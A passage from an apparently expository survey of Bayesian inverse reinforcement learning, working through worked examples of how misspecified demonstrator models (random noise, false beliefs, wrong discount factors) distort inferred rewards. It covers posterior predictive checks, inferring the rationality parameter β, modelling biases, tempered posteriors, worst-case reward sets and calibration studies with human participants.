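Talts et al. and Modrák et al. both recommend posterior predictive checks for finding errors in the model itself. The user infers a posterior from some of the demonstrations, simulates actions under rewards drawn from it, and compares those actions with the held-out demonstrations.

A predicted choice rate can be close to the observed rate overall and still be wrong for particular kinds of choices. In the example of the demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5, the learner who assumes 0.9 predicts that she takes the later reward about 75% of the time overall, close to the actual 73%. Checking the two delays separately shows that the prediction is much too high for the long delay and much too low for the short one.

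A model that passes a test on held-out actions may still have the wrong reward. Holding back more of the misinformed commuter's ordinary mornings can't reveal the mistake, because the inferred road reward of 0.14 (instead of −2) predicts them exactly. After the service cut, her belief about the bus is correct and she continues to wait on 38% of mornings, but the observer's model predicts 25%. Over 100 mornings, she waits on about 13 more than predicted, a gap of three standard deviations. Held-out actions are therefore a better test of the reward if they come from a changed environment.

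Approximate methods can also predict actions about equally well but differ greatly in how well they infer rewards. Bajgar and colleagues measured how far each method's action probabilities were from ValueWalk's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.21 for QVIRL and 0.25 for AVRIL, but QVIRL's 90% intervals contained about 90% of the true rewards, while AVRIL's contained only about half.

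### Breaking the model on purpose

With a simulated demonstrator, researchers can violate an assumption and count how often the intervals still hold. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* did this in 200 random gridworlds with a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time. The learner used the 95% value at risk as an upper bound on its policy's regret. When it assumed a β above 1 and up to 10, the bound was nearly always high enough. With β = 50, the bounds were tighter but often too low, because the learner treated random moves as deliberate. Earlier papers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations.

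Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use such a bound to let a robot decide when it has enough demonstrations. They divide the regret by the difference in return between the optimal policy and a random one:

normalized regret = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^random)

A threshold of 0.3 then means the same thing whatever the scale and zero point of the reward. In simulations, until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, the robot wrongly declared that it had enough of them less than 5% of the time.

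Both experiments used random mistakes, which are relatively easy for the Boltzmann model because the best action remains the most common one. A demonstrator with false beliefs or a different discount factor would be a harder test.

### Learning how reliable the demonstrator is

Instead of fixing β, the learner can give it a prior and infer it together with the reward:

p(R,β|D) ∝ p(D|R,β) p(R) p(β)

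With the Boltzmann model, inferring β along with the reward needs no extra planning, because Q* doesn't depend on β. But the demonstrations may determine only the product of β and the reward. Suppose the demonstrator picks the better option 73 times out of 100, β is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and the reward difference has a standard normal prior. The posterior probability is then 76% for β = 1, with a difference near 1, and 24% for β = 5, with a difference near 0.2. More choices of the same kind hardly change these probabilities. The posterior now includes the true difference of 1, which a fixed β of 5 excluded, but how much weight it gets depends on the prior.

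Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating the demonstrator's reliability in an earlier stage. If she makes 100 choices in which the reward difference is known to be 1 and gets 73 right, the estimate of β is about 1, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.44. This can restore coverage if she is equally reliable in the real task. Each demonstrator needs a separate estimate, since a shared β gives too much weight to careless demonstrators and too little to careful ones. The hierarchical model of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf infers a β for each person, and the sparse-noise model estimates a reliability for each action.

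### Modelling the bias

No value of β can represent a false belief or a wrong discount factor. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) includes such biases in the demonstrator model. Bajgar and colleagues point out that, for a Bayesian learner, this changes only the likelihood.

In the discounting example, let γ be the unknown discount factor and r the later reward, with β and the immediate reward both known to be 1. Equal choice frequencies at the three-step delay imply γ³r = 1. At the one-step delay, she takes the later reward 95% of the time, which implies γr = 4. Dividing the first equation by the second gives γ² = 0.25, so γ = 0.5 and r = 8, both correct. This remedy moves the posterior to the correct values instead of widening it. It requires additional planning for every candidate discount factor. It also requires varied data,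 because with the three-step delay alone, every pair with γ³r = 1 would fit equally well.

Cundy and Filan's experiment with habitual routes is evidence that this can help, though their simulated driver had exactly the type of habit the model allowed for.

A learner who isn't sure which bias is present can average over several models M:

p(R|D) = Σ p(R|D,M) p(M|D)

Suppose the observer thinks the commuter is equally likely to know the true bus probability of 0.5 or to believe it is 0.25. As before, she is equally likely to dislike the walk (−2) or enjoy it (+1). After she waits on 38 of 100 mornings, the posterior probability that she dislikes walking is 87%. It would be practically zero if the observer assumed she knew the true bus probability.

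If the road reward can be anything from −5 to 5, both models fit perfectly. The posterior then has one peak near −2, with about 63% of the probability, and another near 0.14, with about 37%. Observing more ordinary mornings doesn't change this split. Averaging over the models restores the true reward to the posterior, but only because the list of models includes her actual belief. It also requires planning separately under each model for every candidate reward.

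### Noticing that no reward fits

Bobu and colleagues use a low inferred β to detect that none of the rewards a robot considers explains what the person is doing.

The walker chose the longer, shaded route 88 times out of 100. The learner knows only about distance and rules out any liking for it, and with β fixed at 1 it excluded the true reward of −1 per kilometre. If β instead has an exponential prior with mean 1, and the reward per kilometre has a uniform prior from −5 to 0, the walker's choices lower the median of β from 0.69 to about 0.04. The learner then in effect treats those choices as containing little information about distance. Its 90% credible interval for the reward per kilometre runs from about −3.8 to almost 0, which includes the true value, and it would correctly choose the shorter route in a town without shade.

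The interval contains the truth because it stays close to the prior, and the learner still has no information about shade. A low β could also mean that the person is careless. The more serious weakness is that a wrong reward may fit well. If the prior allowed a liking for distance, there would be no warning. The misinformed commuter wouldn't trigger one either.

### Giving the data less weight

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

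p_η(R|D) ∝ p(D|R)^η p(R)

Tempering with η = 0.1 makes a thousand observations count as a hundred, and the interval for a parameter that the data determine well becomes about three times as wide. Tempering does not change the best-fitting reward, whereas lowering β changes the size of the inferred rewards.

Tempering can restore coverage if the model counts the same evidence several times. Suppose the commuter decides once a week and repeats her choice for five days. An observer who treats the days as independent includes the probability of that one decision five times in the likelihood, and setting η = 0.2 corrects this exactly.

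Tempering doesn't repair a false belief. For the misinformed commuter, setting η = 0.1 widens the 95% interval after a thousand mornings from [−0.1, 0.4] to [−0.7, 1.0], which is still centred on the wrong reward and excludes −2. To include −2, the observer would need an η of about 0.005, which counts the thousand mornings as about five. Tempering requires no extra planning, but the ordinary mornings fit the wrong reward perfectly, so the observer can't tell from them that η needs to be that small.

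### Reporting a set of rewards

The worst-case method of Lazzati and Metelli replaces the posterior with a set of compatible rewards. For the demonstrator who goes left 73% of the time and loses at most 0.3 per choice, left could be better by up to 1.11 or worse by up to 0.41. If the learner has to report one number for the difference, the midpoint, 0.35, minimizes the largest possible error, which is 0.76. Lazzati and Metelli call this worst-case error the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If it is too large, the learner needs more evidence or must accept a weaker guarantee. For instance, if the demonstrator also says that she doesn't prefer right, the range shrinks to between 0 and 1.11, and the largest possible error falls to 0.56.

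This worst-case guarantee fails completely if the true reward is outside the set, whereas a 90% interval can be only slightly miscalibrated. Finding the worst case may also be computationally difficult. Lazzati and Metelli's proof-of-concept experiment illustrates their algorithm but doesn't establish how often real people's rewards would fall within such sets.

### Calibration on people

Measuring coverage on people requires knowing their true rewards. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) explains that it starts with simulated demonstrators because those rewards are unknown.

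Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning people a reward. Trinh and colleagues gave 11 participants a random reward function or asked them to design one, then had them demonstrate it in a gridworld and a driving task. On average, 14% of the demonstrations in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. The robot asked for demonstrations in about a quarter of the states, while two simpler stopping rules required more demonstrations. Participants rated its final policies at 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5, but the methods' ratings didn't differ by a statistically significant amount.

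Trinh and colleagues conclude that the robot accurately judged whether it had enough demonstrations. For people, though, they mainly report ratings and numbers of demonstrations, not how often the 95% bound on regret held. Even a complete count would have included only 22 bounds, giving a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the true coverage was 95%. A participant may also not fully adopt her assigned reward, so a failed bound could mean that either the posterior or the assigned reward did not match the reward she was actually pursuing.
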